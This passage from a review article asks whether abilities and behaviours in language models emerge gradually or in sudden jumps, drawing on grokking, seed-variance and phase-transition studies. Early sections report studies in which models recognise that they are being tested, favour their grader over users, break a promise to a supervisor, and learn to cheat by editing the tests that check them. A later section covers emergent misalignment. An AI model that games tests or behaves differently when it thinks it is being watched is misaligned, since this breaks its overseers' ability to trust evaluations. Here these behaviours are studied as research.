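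*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and found no smooth law. In the next table, a score of 0.5 means the internal signal doesn't separate tests from ordinary use at all, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Depth runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

| Qwen 2.5 model, parameters | Best score in any layer | Depth of the best layer |
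| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 3 billion | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 7 billion | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 14 billion | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 32 billion | 0.73 | 0.03 |

In Google's Gemma 2 family, the score fell as the models got larger, from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. When Manek asked the models directly whether a prompt came from a test, the smallest Gemma was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%, about chance.

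The move from the last layers to the first looks like the most promising sign of a jump, but it could easily be an artefact of how the best layer is chosen. The best layer is whichever scores highest, so if an early and a late layer are almost tied, a tiny change in either score can move the best layer from one end of the network to the other. The scores of all the layers at each size would show whether this happened.

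The way models recognise a test may also change with size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked models to explain their judgments. Below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In models of around 12 billion, about 60% did, and about 35% came from remembering known tests or working out the purpose of the prompt. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and results from a few sizes can't show whether the shift was gradual. None of these three studies reports several training runs at the same size, so they can't show whether models of one size fall into two groups.

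### A design for reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency at four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, all taken before any safety training.

The researchers trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents saying that the grader preferred one style of code and another party, such as the users, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then measured how far the two copies' code differed in the direction of the grader's stated preferences, which showed how strongly the model sided with the grader. This took 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the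 difference grew from the early to the late checkpoints whenever the grader was one of the two parties, and changed comparatively little when it wasn't.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
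| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These results are good evidence that the tendency grew during this run, but they are little help in deciding whether it jumped. Four checkpoints are too few to locate a sudden rise, and an average over 14 sets of tasks could hide jumps that came at different times. Højmark and colleagues also had only one run, which they list as a limitation, so they could not check whether runs fall into two clusters.

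In the promise test, opposite beliefs lead to a wider gap in behaviour later in training. This looks a little like divergence, but the copies started with opposite beliefs rather than nearly identical ones. As with the profit-sharing survey, an ordinary interaction, here between belief and amount of training, could produce the same pattern.

To test for a jump, researchers would need a condition they can raise and lower, and the same paper suggests one. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on coding problems where it could edit the tests that checked its code, and the model learned to cheat by editing them. On short programming tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. Researchers could therefore use the share of training problems with editable tests as the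 control variable and the size of this difference as the behavioural variable.

The experiment could then go as follows:

1. Take the original model and the cheating one as two starting points.
2. Train copies of both with editable tests in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the problems, using five seeds for each combination. This makes 60 runs.
3. Prompt the model to try editing the tests in 1% of its attempts, so that cheating never becomes too rare to spread if it pays.
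4. Measure the difference in favour of the grader halfway through each run and again at the end, to see whether it is still moving. With two opposing sets of documents each time, this takes 240 fine-tuned copies, compared with 144 for the four o3 checkpoints.
5. If the two starting points lead to different results at some share, push further copies to a difference of about 60 points, restore that share and continue training.

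If both starting points lead to the same result at every share, and intermediate shares give intermediate results, the tendency is gradual. If the results from the two starting points stay different at some shares, and the copies placed in the middle move towards one end or the other, that would be evidence of both hysteresis and inaccessibility.

The answer would also matter to developers. Suppose the original model starts to side strongly with the grader when the share of editable tests rises above 40%, and the cheating model stops doing so only when the share falls below 10%. If a developer noticed the problem at 45% and cut the share to 30%, a new model would not develop the tendency, but the model already trained would keep it.

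## Do repeated training runs split into two groups?

On some narrow tasks, repeated runs do split into two groups. When researchers train the same small network hundreds of times and change only the random seed, many runs solve the task almost perfectly, many fail almost completely, and few end up in between. This bimodality also appears in continuous scores, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it. There is less evidence for two other flags, inaccessibility and divergence.

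### Hundreds of runs of one recipe

Most of the evidence comes from a four-task study by Zhao and colleagues, first published as *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025).

| Task | Runs per setting | What they varied | What the test required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting from one number to another | 250 | 1 to 8 layers, or width from 64 to 1,024 | Length 60, after training on lengths up to 30 |
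| Addition, with the answer's digits reversed | 200 | 1 to 12 layers, or width from 64 to 768 | Length 40, after training on lengths up to 35 |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 80 for the smaller model, 20 for the larger | Share of exam questions in the training data | New exam questions |
| Turning statements into questions | 80 | 3 to 6 layers, or the mix of sentences | Sentences on which a shortcut fails |

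For the exam, they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random connections, and trained them on a mix of news and exam questions. This takes much less compute than training 80 language models from scratch, but a partly erased model may relearn a skill differently from how it first learned it.

In the grammar task, the network has to turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. The correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front. A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, here "doesn't", and produces nonsense. Both rules give the right answer on every question in the training data, but on the test a network that follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that follows the simpler rule scores 0%.

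All the smallest networks failed. A group of highly successful runs appeared once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Making the networks even larger mainly moved runs from the failing group to the successful one, much as older children in Bentler's conservation data moved between two fixed clusters.

Zhao and colleagues tracked how the whole set of scores changed with network size by measuring its Wasserstein-L2 distance from the scores of the largest networks. With equal numbers of runs, this means sorting both sets from lowest to highest, pairing the scores in order, and taking the root mean square of the differences. Suppose that, in 100 runs of the largest networks, 80 score 100 and 20 score 0. If all 100 runs at another size score 0, the distance is √(0.8 × 100²), or about 89. If 40 of those runs score 100 and 60 score 0, the distance is about 63.

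In the addition task, the distance dropped sharply when the successful group first appeared, then changed more gradually. The distance alone can't show that there are two groups, because in this example 100 runs that all scored 40 would have a distance of 57. We need the histograms to show that, and they had two clear peaks at many sizes.

The researchers then replaced right-or-wrong marking with continuous measures. For addition and counting, they recorded the lowest probability the network gave to any correct token in an answer, averaged over many answers. The runs still formed two groups on both tasks, though the failing group in counting was more spread out. On the exam, the loss separated groups of weak runs with similar accuracy. In the grammar task, Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from a single peak, was significant. By contrast, the training loss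 of 80 language-model runs formed one smooth cluster. The runs had learned their training text about equally well but differed in a particular skill.

### A jump in the typical score

Suppose that failing runs always score 5, successful runs always score 95, and larger networks succeed more often.

| Network size | Share of successful runs | Average score | Most common score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
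| 1 | 10% | 14 | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 32 | 5 |
| 3 | 45% | 45.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 55% | 54.5 | 95 |
| 5 | 70% | 68 | 95 |
| 6 | 90% | 86 | 95 |

Between sizes 3 and 4, the average score rises by 9 points and the most common score by 90. The most common score rises so much only because success becomes more likely than failure at size 4.

Developers usually train only one model of each size. With these odds, about 40% of such series would show a single clean jump from 5 to 95, at a size that depends on luck. In nearly all the others, at least one model would fail even though a smaller one succeeded.

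Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on the addition task. The most common score jumped at one model size, while the average and the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where the successful group first appeared. On the counting task, as network width increased, runs succeeded less often at first and then more often, so the average score fell and then recovered. The scores of the successful runs kept rising with width.

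A sudden gain from one model size to the next therefore doesn't necessarily mean that any network jumped. Averaging hid jumps in individual children, whereas training only one network per size can suggest a threshold even when the odds of success change gradually. The odds can also change steeply. In the grammar task, the average score rose from near 0 to about 80% once sentences that favour the correct rule made up 10% of the mix.

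### Sudden gains within a run

Baherwani and colleagues studied 50 training runs of the Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). In their main task, the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing one. They recorded the first checkpoint at which the model's top choice was the correct token.

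All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million solved the task, but some of the smaller models had not solved it when training ended at step 143,000. Runs of the same size succeeded at very different times, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. The results were similar for repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people a sentence refers to.

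The gains coincided with new attention patterns. Two heads work together to copy a string. One attends to the previous token, so each position carries a record of the token before it. The other uses these records to find where the current token appeared earlier and copies what followed. Neither head is much use without the other, and the same was true of the two connections in the stripped-down network. Those connections grew logistically, so fast but gradual growth could also explain the sharp gains in Pythia.

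The evidence that attention patterns cause the gains is fairly strong. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted patterns from one checkpoint to the one before, and also intervened during training on an artificial task. A small network received 16 random binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each showing whether the sum of three particular input digits was odd or even. For each output, the network had to learn which of 560 possible sets of three inputs mattered.

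The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped for one output at a time. In the drop that the researchers examined closely, two heads had just begun to focus on the right inputs. When the researchers biased the heads towards those inputs from the start, the network learned almost immediately. With eight relevant inputs instead of three, each output has 12,870 possible sets of inputs. The network made almost no progress on this version in 10,000 steps without the bias, but finished in under 1,000 steps with it.

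Larger models may succeed more often because they have more attention heads, which *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion article, compares to lottery tickets. If each head independently had a 10% chance of finding the right pattern, a network with eight heads would succeed 57% of the time and one with 32 heads 97%. These numbers are only illustrative, since real tasks often need several heads to work together, but they show how the share of successful runs could rise smoothly with model size without any cusp.

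### Studies that found no clear split

Runs can also jump at different times and all eventually learn the task. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer networks with the same settings and different seeds. All 30 learned to continue repeated passages, the first after 5,650 steps and the last after 7,400. If Howe had stopped them all at step 6,500, they would have formed two groups, those that had learned and those that hadn't. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) simulated 3,200 cases at each network depth, with different data and starting connections. All of them learned the task when training ran its full length, but at different times.

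*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of the same 50 Pythia runs on multiple-choice benchmarks. Runs of the same size did about equally well, apart from two at 410 million parameters whose loss had spiked during training. This doesn't contradict the split on copying, because a broad score can hide a split on a much narrower skill. The runs also often chose different answers, with agreement of only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

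Failing runs don't always form a group either. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models that differed only in their starting connections and the order of their data. Five ended with a perplexity (a form of the loss, so lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Three runs are too few to rule out a second cluster, but these look more like three different failures.

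Researchers rarely train a large model enough times to tell whether the runs split into two groups. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent to correct particular mistakes. In the hardest of three cases, ten runs seemed to form two groups, and a run had about a 30% chance of ending up in the group that failed. The dip test gave p = .07, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Most of their other results come from five runs each. With a 30% failure rate, 17% of five-run sets would contain no failures and another 36% would contain only one, so more than half would show little or no sign of a second group.

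Sahu and Pandey also found that the seed explained at most 10% of the variation in each of the three cases. The rest came mainly from the choice of data sample and from small, uncontrolled differences between runs. A study that changes only the seed might therefore miss much of the variation in such models.

### Is size the splitting variable?

None of these studies uses the cusp model, so any comparison with it is an interpretation. The grammar task comes closest to divergence. When 90% of the sentences that favoured one rule over another supported the correct rule, the scores of Zhao and colleagues' three-layer networks formed a single group around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. In cusp terms, a single valley in the middle was replaced by one on each side, as happens when the splitting variable rises.

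Addition looks different because there was no middle group to divide. The small networks all failed, and the successful group appeared far above them. The cusp model produces this pattern when the normal variable rises and a second valley appears far from the first. Size might therefore play different roles in different tasks, or a mixture of both roles.

A test of divergence would follow nearly identical systems as the splitting variable rises, so comparing separately trained networks of different sizes isn't enough. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues came closer in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) by copying a network, making a tiny change to one copy, and training both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single connection was enough to send the copies to different low points in the loss, with higher loss along the straight line between them. The same small change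 no longer had this effect later in training.

The two copies still performed about equally well, even though their connections had diverged. Wider networks were also more stable, the opposite of what we would expect if width were the splitting variable. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports something similar for next-token predictions. Runs with different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly became more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. Both studies looked at the network as a whole, so size could still split runs on a particular skill, but it isn't a general splitting variable.

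### Is the middle unstable?

As with conservation, a shortage of middle scores doesn't show that a system couldn't stay in the middle. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) provide better evidence in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, because they followed individual runs on the grammar task. They trained 50 networks on each data mix and tested them every 2,000 steps. To measure how unsteady a run was, they averaged the size of the change in accuracy from one test to the next. A run that scored 40, 70, 30 and 60 would have an average change of 33 points, and one that scored 50, 51, 50 and 51 would have an average of 1.

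Every steady run in this experiment ended at either 0% or 100%. The runs that ended in between had been swinging up and down during training. This is evidence of inaccessibility, since networks passed through intermediate scores but did not settle there.

This isn't quite what the cusp model predicts, though. Even if strong noise kept knocking the ball from one valley to the other, most scores should still be near 0% or 100%. Plotting all the scores from the unsteady runs would test this. If most are near those two ends, the networks were switching between two rules. If many are in between, the networks were probably using a changing mixture of both.

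With a different training set, networks could be stable without committing to either rule. When the practice sentences had fewer than five different grammatical structures, networks memorised them, applying the correct rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones, and their scores were steady. With 5 to 20 structures the runs were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on a rule. The variety of the data therefore seems at least as good a candidate for the splitting variable as size, and researchers can change it during training.

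The published histogram shows only final scores, so we don't know whether the three-layer networks that scored around 70% were holding steady or swinging. If their scores were steady, the networks had a stable middle state, but if the scores were swinging, the histogram's single peak would be misleading.

The Pythia results raise a different problem, which is that a model can learn only part of a skill. Baherwani and colleagues saw a sharp gain on each example, but at different times for different examples of the same task. At 410 million parameters, all ten runs solved the main copying example, but only seven solved every variant. A score over many examples could therefore rise much more gradually than the score on one.

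### Stuck or slow?

Some failing runs may only need more time. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that a network may fail to learn to reason either because it had an unfavourable start or because it trained too little. Howe likewise separates runs that would have succeeded with more training from runs that could not succeed. His one-layer networks, for example, never learned to continue repeated passages, because that takes two layers.

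A slow run may be near a saddle, a point where the loss surface is flat but falls away in at least one direction. The network can take a long time to leave, even though no valley traps it there. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), the wait before the jump varied considerably between three seeds, as one would expect near a saddle. The wait also grew from about 1,600 steps to about 3,950 when the researchers doubled the size of the data set.

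Longer training can help to distinguish runs that are still escaping from runs in a valley of their own. Suppose half the runs have succeeded by step 30,000. If the others escape at a constant rate, with half of those remaining succeeding every 30,000 steps, then 75% should have succeeded by step 60,000 and 88% by step 90,000. If the failing runs are in a valley of their own, the share should stay near 50%. Zhao and colleagues stopped their addition runs at 30,000 steps, so we can't tell from those runs which explanation is right.

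Their grammar runs are more informative. These lasted 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues' runs, and still ended in two groups. But both studies made each training step smaller as the run went on, so the final scores may look more stable than they are. Earlier work on the task is another reason for caution. In 2023, Shikhar Murty and colleagues showed that some networks of this type learn the correct rule if training continues long after they have mastered the practice questions. Before that, researchers had concluded that these networks tend to learn the shortcut.

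Even a run that never improves may not be in a valley. Zhao and colleagues trained the addition networks until they had mastered the lengths in the training data, and put no penalty on large connections. The failing networks had almost no training error left to correct, so further training would hardly have changed them. They may have been on a wide, flat floor, with no hump between them and the successful networks. Longer training can't distinguish a flat floor from a valley, but training copies that start at a middle score could. The copies would stay at that score on a flat floor, but would drift towards one end or the other if there were two valleys.

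## Do trained networks show hysteresis or warning signs?

Some small networks show hysteresis. Under identical training conditions, a network can learn a skill almost at once or go without it for thousands of passes through the data, depending on its starting state. In language models, the results that look like hysteresis have simpler explanations. Some proposed warning signs appeared at the same time as the change rather than before it. Others came earlier, but none has yet proved reliable, and one also appeared in networks that never changed.

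### First-order and second-order transitions

Researchers in this area borrow terms from physics. In a first-order transition, a system switches between two distinct states that are both stable at the transition, as water and steam are at the boiling point. In a second-order transition, a new state grows continuously out of the old one.

The cusp model contains both kinds of transition. If α stays at 0 while β rises through zero, the single valley at y = 0 flattens and splits in two, and the ball moves to √β or −√β. It has moved 0.1 by β = 0.01 and 0.32 by β = 0.1. This is fast, but it is gradual change by the definition used for children, because the ball could have rested at any point on the way. If β stays at 3 while α rises, the deepest valley switches from y = −1.73 to y = 1.73 as α passes 0, which is a first-order transition.

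Physicists place a first-order transition where the two valleys are equally deep, before the old valley has flattened at all. If noise carries the ball over the hump there, no warning signs appear. Warning signs appear only if the ball stays in its old valley almost until the edge at α = 2. A second-order transition always comes with a flat valley, so this more gradual change is easier to anticipate.

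In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998) found both kinds in one family of small networks. A "student" network learns from examples produced by a "teacher" network with the same number of hidden units. With little data, every student unit resembles all the teacher's units equally, but with enough data, each specialises in copying one of them. The control variable is the number of examples, scaled by the number of connections and the noise in training.

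With two hidden units, specialisation starts from zero at a value of 23.7 and grows continuously. With three or more, the transition is first-order. For five units, the calculation gives these ranges:

| Amount of data (scaled) | Stable states | Deeper valley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 44.3 | Unspecialised | Unspecialised |
| 44.3 to 46.6 | Both | Unspecialised |
| 46.6 to 62.8 | Both | Specialised |
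| Above 62.8 | Specialised | Specialised |

With little noise, a network that received more and more data would therefore specialise near 62.8, and one that lost data would stay specialised down to about 44.3. In large networks, the unspecialised state lasts much longer as data is added, up to about 4π times the number of hidden units. For 100 units this limit is about 1,260, although the specialised state is already the deeper one at around 69.

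The number of units matters because of symmetry. With two units, swapping the student's resemblances to the two teacher units leaves the landscape unchanged, so a single valley can split evenly, as it does in the cusp model at α = 0. Three or more units lack this symmetry. Biehl and colleagues made their calculation for very noisy training, and their simulations with less noise agreed qualitatively. But they did not raise and lower the amount of data, so they did not test the predicted hysteresis.

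### Transitions in a finite model

Lavie and colleagues point out in their theory of copying that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. The probability of a state is proportional to exp(−Λs), where s is the height of the ground and Λ grows with the size of the system. If one valley is 0.01 deeper than another, then after very long training the network is only 2.7 times as likely to be in the deeper valley at Λ = 100, but about 22,000 times as likely at Λ = 1,000. So in a finite model the average behaviour changes smoothly over a narrow range, which shrinks as the system grows.

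The hump between the two valleys also grows with Λ, which makes crossings much rarer. A finite model can therefore stay in one valley for longer than anyone will train it. The catastrophe flags test for this, so they don't require an infinite system.

Two valleys don't guarantee a delay, though. With the usual form of attention, all of Lavie and colleagues' trained networks ended in the deeper valley, so copying appeared close to the predicted 300 examples. They trained a new network for each amount of data and never retrained one with an amount on the other side of the threshold. The result is what we would expect if ordinary training easily gets past the hump, at least from random starting connections.

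### Grokking and ungrokking

In grokking, a network masters its training examples early but does badly on new ones, and learns to generalise only after much more training. The standard task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and is tested on others.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe a network that had memorised its training pairs by step 200. Its test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and it generalised well by step 6,000. They attribute the delay to competition between two mechanisms inside the network. One memorises answers and develops quickly, while a slower one computes the answers and can produce them just as confidently with smaller connections. Weight decay, a penalty on large connections, therefore favours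 the mechanism that computes.

Memorising becomes less efficient with every extra example, while computing does not. Below some critical amount of data, memorising should therefore be more efficient, and a network that already generalises should return to memorising. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all the pairs and then continuing the training on a small subset. The networks did lose their ability to generalise, an effect the researchers named ungrokking. Test accuracy fell steeply, to almost zero on the smallest subsets. Weight decay made almost no difference to where the fall happened or how steep it was, so it did not behave like a splitting variable here.

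Networks started and stopped generalising at different amounts of data, as hysteresis requires:

| Starting network | Training pairs at about 70% test accuracy | Share of all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random connections | About 2,000 | 16% |
| Already trained on all pairs | 800–1,000 | 6–8% |

This gap is large, but slow learning may explain much of it. The time to grok grows faster than exponentially as the data shrinks, and some networks stayed near middling accuracy for millions of passes before they generalised fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the others would have done so with more training, which would narrow the gap. The figure of 2,000 also comes from a single run. Of the 200 runs that started from random connections, at least six clearly ended with partial generalisation.

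In a more direct comparison, they trained networks from both starting points on the same amounts of data. The networks that had already generalised always reached a lower training loss, so the others had not found the best available solution. Those networks were either trapped or still moving toward it.

The middle scores are evidence against a jump. Networks that had already generalised settled at middling accuracy on subsets of intermediate size, and the final accuracy changed smoothly with the amount of data. In the cusp model, hysteresis comes with a range of middle values in which no state is stable. Varma and colleagues suggest instead that the starting point affects which mechanisms training finds, and they call a single critical amount of data "an oversimplified concept". According to *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), the amount of data needed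 to generalise also depends on model size, with larger networks needing less.

### When does weight decay create two valleys?

The theory of competing mechanisms permits either one valley or two. Varma and colleagues built a simplified model in which producing a share w of the output takes connections of total size proportional to w^(1/κ), where κ roughly corresponds to the number of layers. If the network's total output stays fixed, the penalty is proportional to

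G w^(2/κ) + M (1 − w)^(2/κ)

Here w is the share that the network computes rather than memorises, and G and M are the penalties for computing and memorising. At κ = 1 the only minimum is at w = M/(G + M), which rises smoothly as M increases. At κ = 3 the only minima are at w = 0, where the network memorises everything, and w = 1, where it computes everything.

The same exponent appears in work on deep linear networks, which multiply their inputs by several layers of connections and do nothing else. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, use a loss that we can write for one learnable feature as

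(s − 1)²/2 + (c/2) s^(2/L)

where s is how strongly the network uses the feature, c is the strength of the weight decay and L is the number of layers. Solving for the stable values of s gives:

| Weight decay, c | Two layers | Three layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 or 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 or 0.61 |
| 1.3 | 0.35 | 0 or 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

In a two-layer network, the feature fades gradually as c rises. In a three-layer network, it persists until c is about 1.42, and then its strength s drops abruptly from 0.25 to zero. If c falls again, a network without noise never recovers the feature while any weight decay remains, because training always pushes s back towards zero when it is close to zero.

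Training is noisy because each step uses a random batch of examples. Ersoy and Wiesner tested whether this noise could free a trapped network. Their network had three layers, 170 connections and two features to learn. It learned both in about 10 passes through the data when it started from random connections. A network left with only one feature by heavier weight decay took about 5,500 passes under the same conditions to learn the other, which it did abruptly. A network that had lost both took more than 10,000.

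This is the clearest hysteresis in a trained network so far, because only the starting state differed. The trapped state eventually ended, as Kramers's formula predicts for a valley in a noisy system. The logarithm of the waiting time also rose almost linearly with batch size divided by step size (R² = 0.991), as the formula predicts. However, the experiment varied only the step size, and smaller steps slow any kind of learning.

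It is less clear that this explains grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner reproduced a grokking curve with only 25 training examples, but they started the network in the trapped state. Ordinary grokking starts from random connections, and in their main experiment a network that started that way was never trapped. Networks also memorise their training examples before they grok, and a linear network cannot memorise arbitrary examples.

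*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) describes memorisation as a saddle rather than a valley, with weight decay pushing the network off it. If so, the memorising state was never stable, and grokking is a slow departure from it rather than a jump. Varying only the batch size could test this. Larger batches reduce gradient noise, which should greatly lengthen the delay before grokking if the network is in a valley, but should matter much less if weight decay is pushing it off a saddle.

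### Is grokking a first-order transition?

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) studied networks at equilibrium, using the amount of data, the noise or the network's width as the control variable instead of training time. In their calculation, a hidden unit can either align with the structure of the task or remain unaligned. Near the transition, the network contains both aligned and unaligned units, like droplets of water in vapour.

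For remainder addition, this mixed state begins when the noise falls to 0.227 and ends at 0.175, and the error shrinks by about 30% in between. So each unit can jump while the network improves gradually, just as individual children can jump while their group's average changes gradually. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks on a related task, and the transition became sharper as they scaled up the problem, as their theory predicted. But they trained to equilibrium, where the starting state no longer matters, so their experiments could not show hysteresis.

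Later work has questioned the first-order label. Ersoy and Wiesner report that Zhang and colleagues looked for the barrier that a first-order transition requires and found none. Zhang and colleagues proposed instead that the network relaxes slowly, as glass does.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether the change sharpens as the task grows. They replaced 113 with primes up to 397 and trained 50 seeds at each setting. They measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in a few directions, rather than its accuracy. The change, at about 40% of all pairs, became sharper with larger primes. The peak in variance between seeds also kept growing, and a power law fitted it better than a curve that levels off (by 16.8 points of AIC in the closer study).

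That is evidence against one simple kind of smooth change. It doesn't show two coexisting states, because the seeds formed a single cluster even at the largest primes. One statistic suggested a first-order transition but the shape of the distribution did not, so Bi and colleagues left the question open. Their runs stopped at 40,000 steps, and networks with less data take longer to grok, so the time limit may have helped create the threshold.

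Bigger surveys of training settings don't test for hysteresis either. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 1,890 small networks trained with different step sizes and weight decays, and maps which settings led to grokking. Each network started afresh, so the map has only one boundary, and hysteresis would require two.

### Two routes to the same setting

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports hysteresis in Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Pollanen used direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the preferred one, and varied a setting that scales this preference. One group of models trained at 0.01 for 200 steps, and another trained at 0.02 for 200 steps followed by 0.01 for 200 more.

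On three logic questions, the first group favoured the correct answers by an average margin of 0.29, while the second favoured the wrong ones by 0.12 (p = .032, with five seeds). Both groups finished at the same setting, but the second had trained for twice as long. There was no third group that trained at 0.01 for all 400 steps, so we can't tell whether the second group did worse because of the higher setting or the extra training. Even with that group, 200 steps may be too few for a model to settle.

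The sharp changes in the main sweep are also doubtful. The logic score was 0.16 at a setting of 0.008, −0.06 at 0.009 and 0.04 at 0.010, with one run at each. Pollanen repeated the training at 0.006 with five seeds, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13. With that much noise, two runs would often differ by 0.2 even if the setting had no effect. One of the other two models kept a negative logic score throughout, and the other changed smoothly.

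### Does misalignment reverse at the same point?

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code could also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Arnold and Lörch (2025) looked for order parameters for this change, which are single numbers that distinguish the two states. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that behaviour changed well after a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push the model's connections to change. They treated the peak as an early warning.

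Scoring alone can produce such a lag. In the earlier example of ten-token answers, suppose the chance of getting each token right grows logistically. That chance grows fastest at 50%, when almost no whole answers are right, and it must reach 93% before half the answers are right. Learning therefore peaks before the visible change, although nothing has jumped.

The peak has not proved reliable either. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They found no clear peak in the gradient norm apart from one at about step 200 that they considered spurious. The trained parameters changed direction sharply at that step only in the first phase.

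Rao and colleagues' behavioural results at first looked like strong hysteresis. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and then stayed aligned when training returned to the risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the fast recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again, so the apparent hysteresis had depended heavily on this difference in style.

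*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports fast recovery on harmless data, however long the harmful training lasted. We might expect a slower recovery if harmful training had moved the model into a valley of its own, but harmless data may remove that valley, so a quick recovery is compatible with a jump.

In both studies, the researchers switched completely from one kind of data to the other instead of changing the mix in small steps, so neither tested whether misalignment reverses at the same point at which it appeared.

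### Signals before a change

A useful warning has to appear before the change and stay absent when no change follows. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), a signal from the network's internal activity peaked at about the time generalisation began, so it helps to date the change afterwards but isn't a warning.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* describes a signal that does come earlier, with a longer lead when weight decay is weak. But the loss surface also curved strongly downward in some directions in networks without weight decay. These networks never grokked, so treating that curvature alone as a warning would have produced a false alarm in all of those runs.

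Variance does rise near some changes. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Susceptibility, a measure related to the size of fluctuations, peaked after about 100 steps, as did the correlations between units. Accuracy was already rising quickly by then, so the peaks gave no advance warning either. The transition also faded in larger networks, which makes the signal less promising for large models.

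In Pollanen's runs, variance between seeds peaked at a setting of 0.006, just below the 0.008 at which the logic score first became positive, as we would expect of a warning sign. However, the variance was estimated from only five runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. Measuring variance between seeds also requires several complete training runs at each setting, so a developer training a single model can't use it as a warning.

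Lavie and colleagues conclude from their theory that, with the usual form of attention, copying should appear without warning, because the old valley is still intact when the new one becomes deeper. With linear attention, growing fluctuations should come first, though they knew of only one study that had used such fluctuations. Their own simulations with linear attention fluctuated strongly near the later, gradual shift towards copying, which they don't count as a phase transition. Strong fluctuations can therefore accompany gradual change, and a jump can happen without them.

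A test of critical slowing down requires timing a network's recovery from a small disturbance, which none of these experiments did. Ersoy and Wiesner measured how long networks took to escape from one valley to another. As a valley grows shallower, escaping it takes less time, but recovery within it should take longer.
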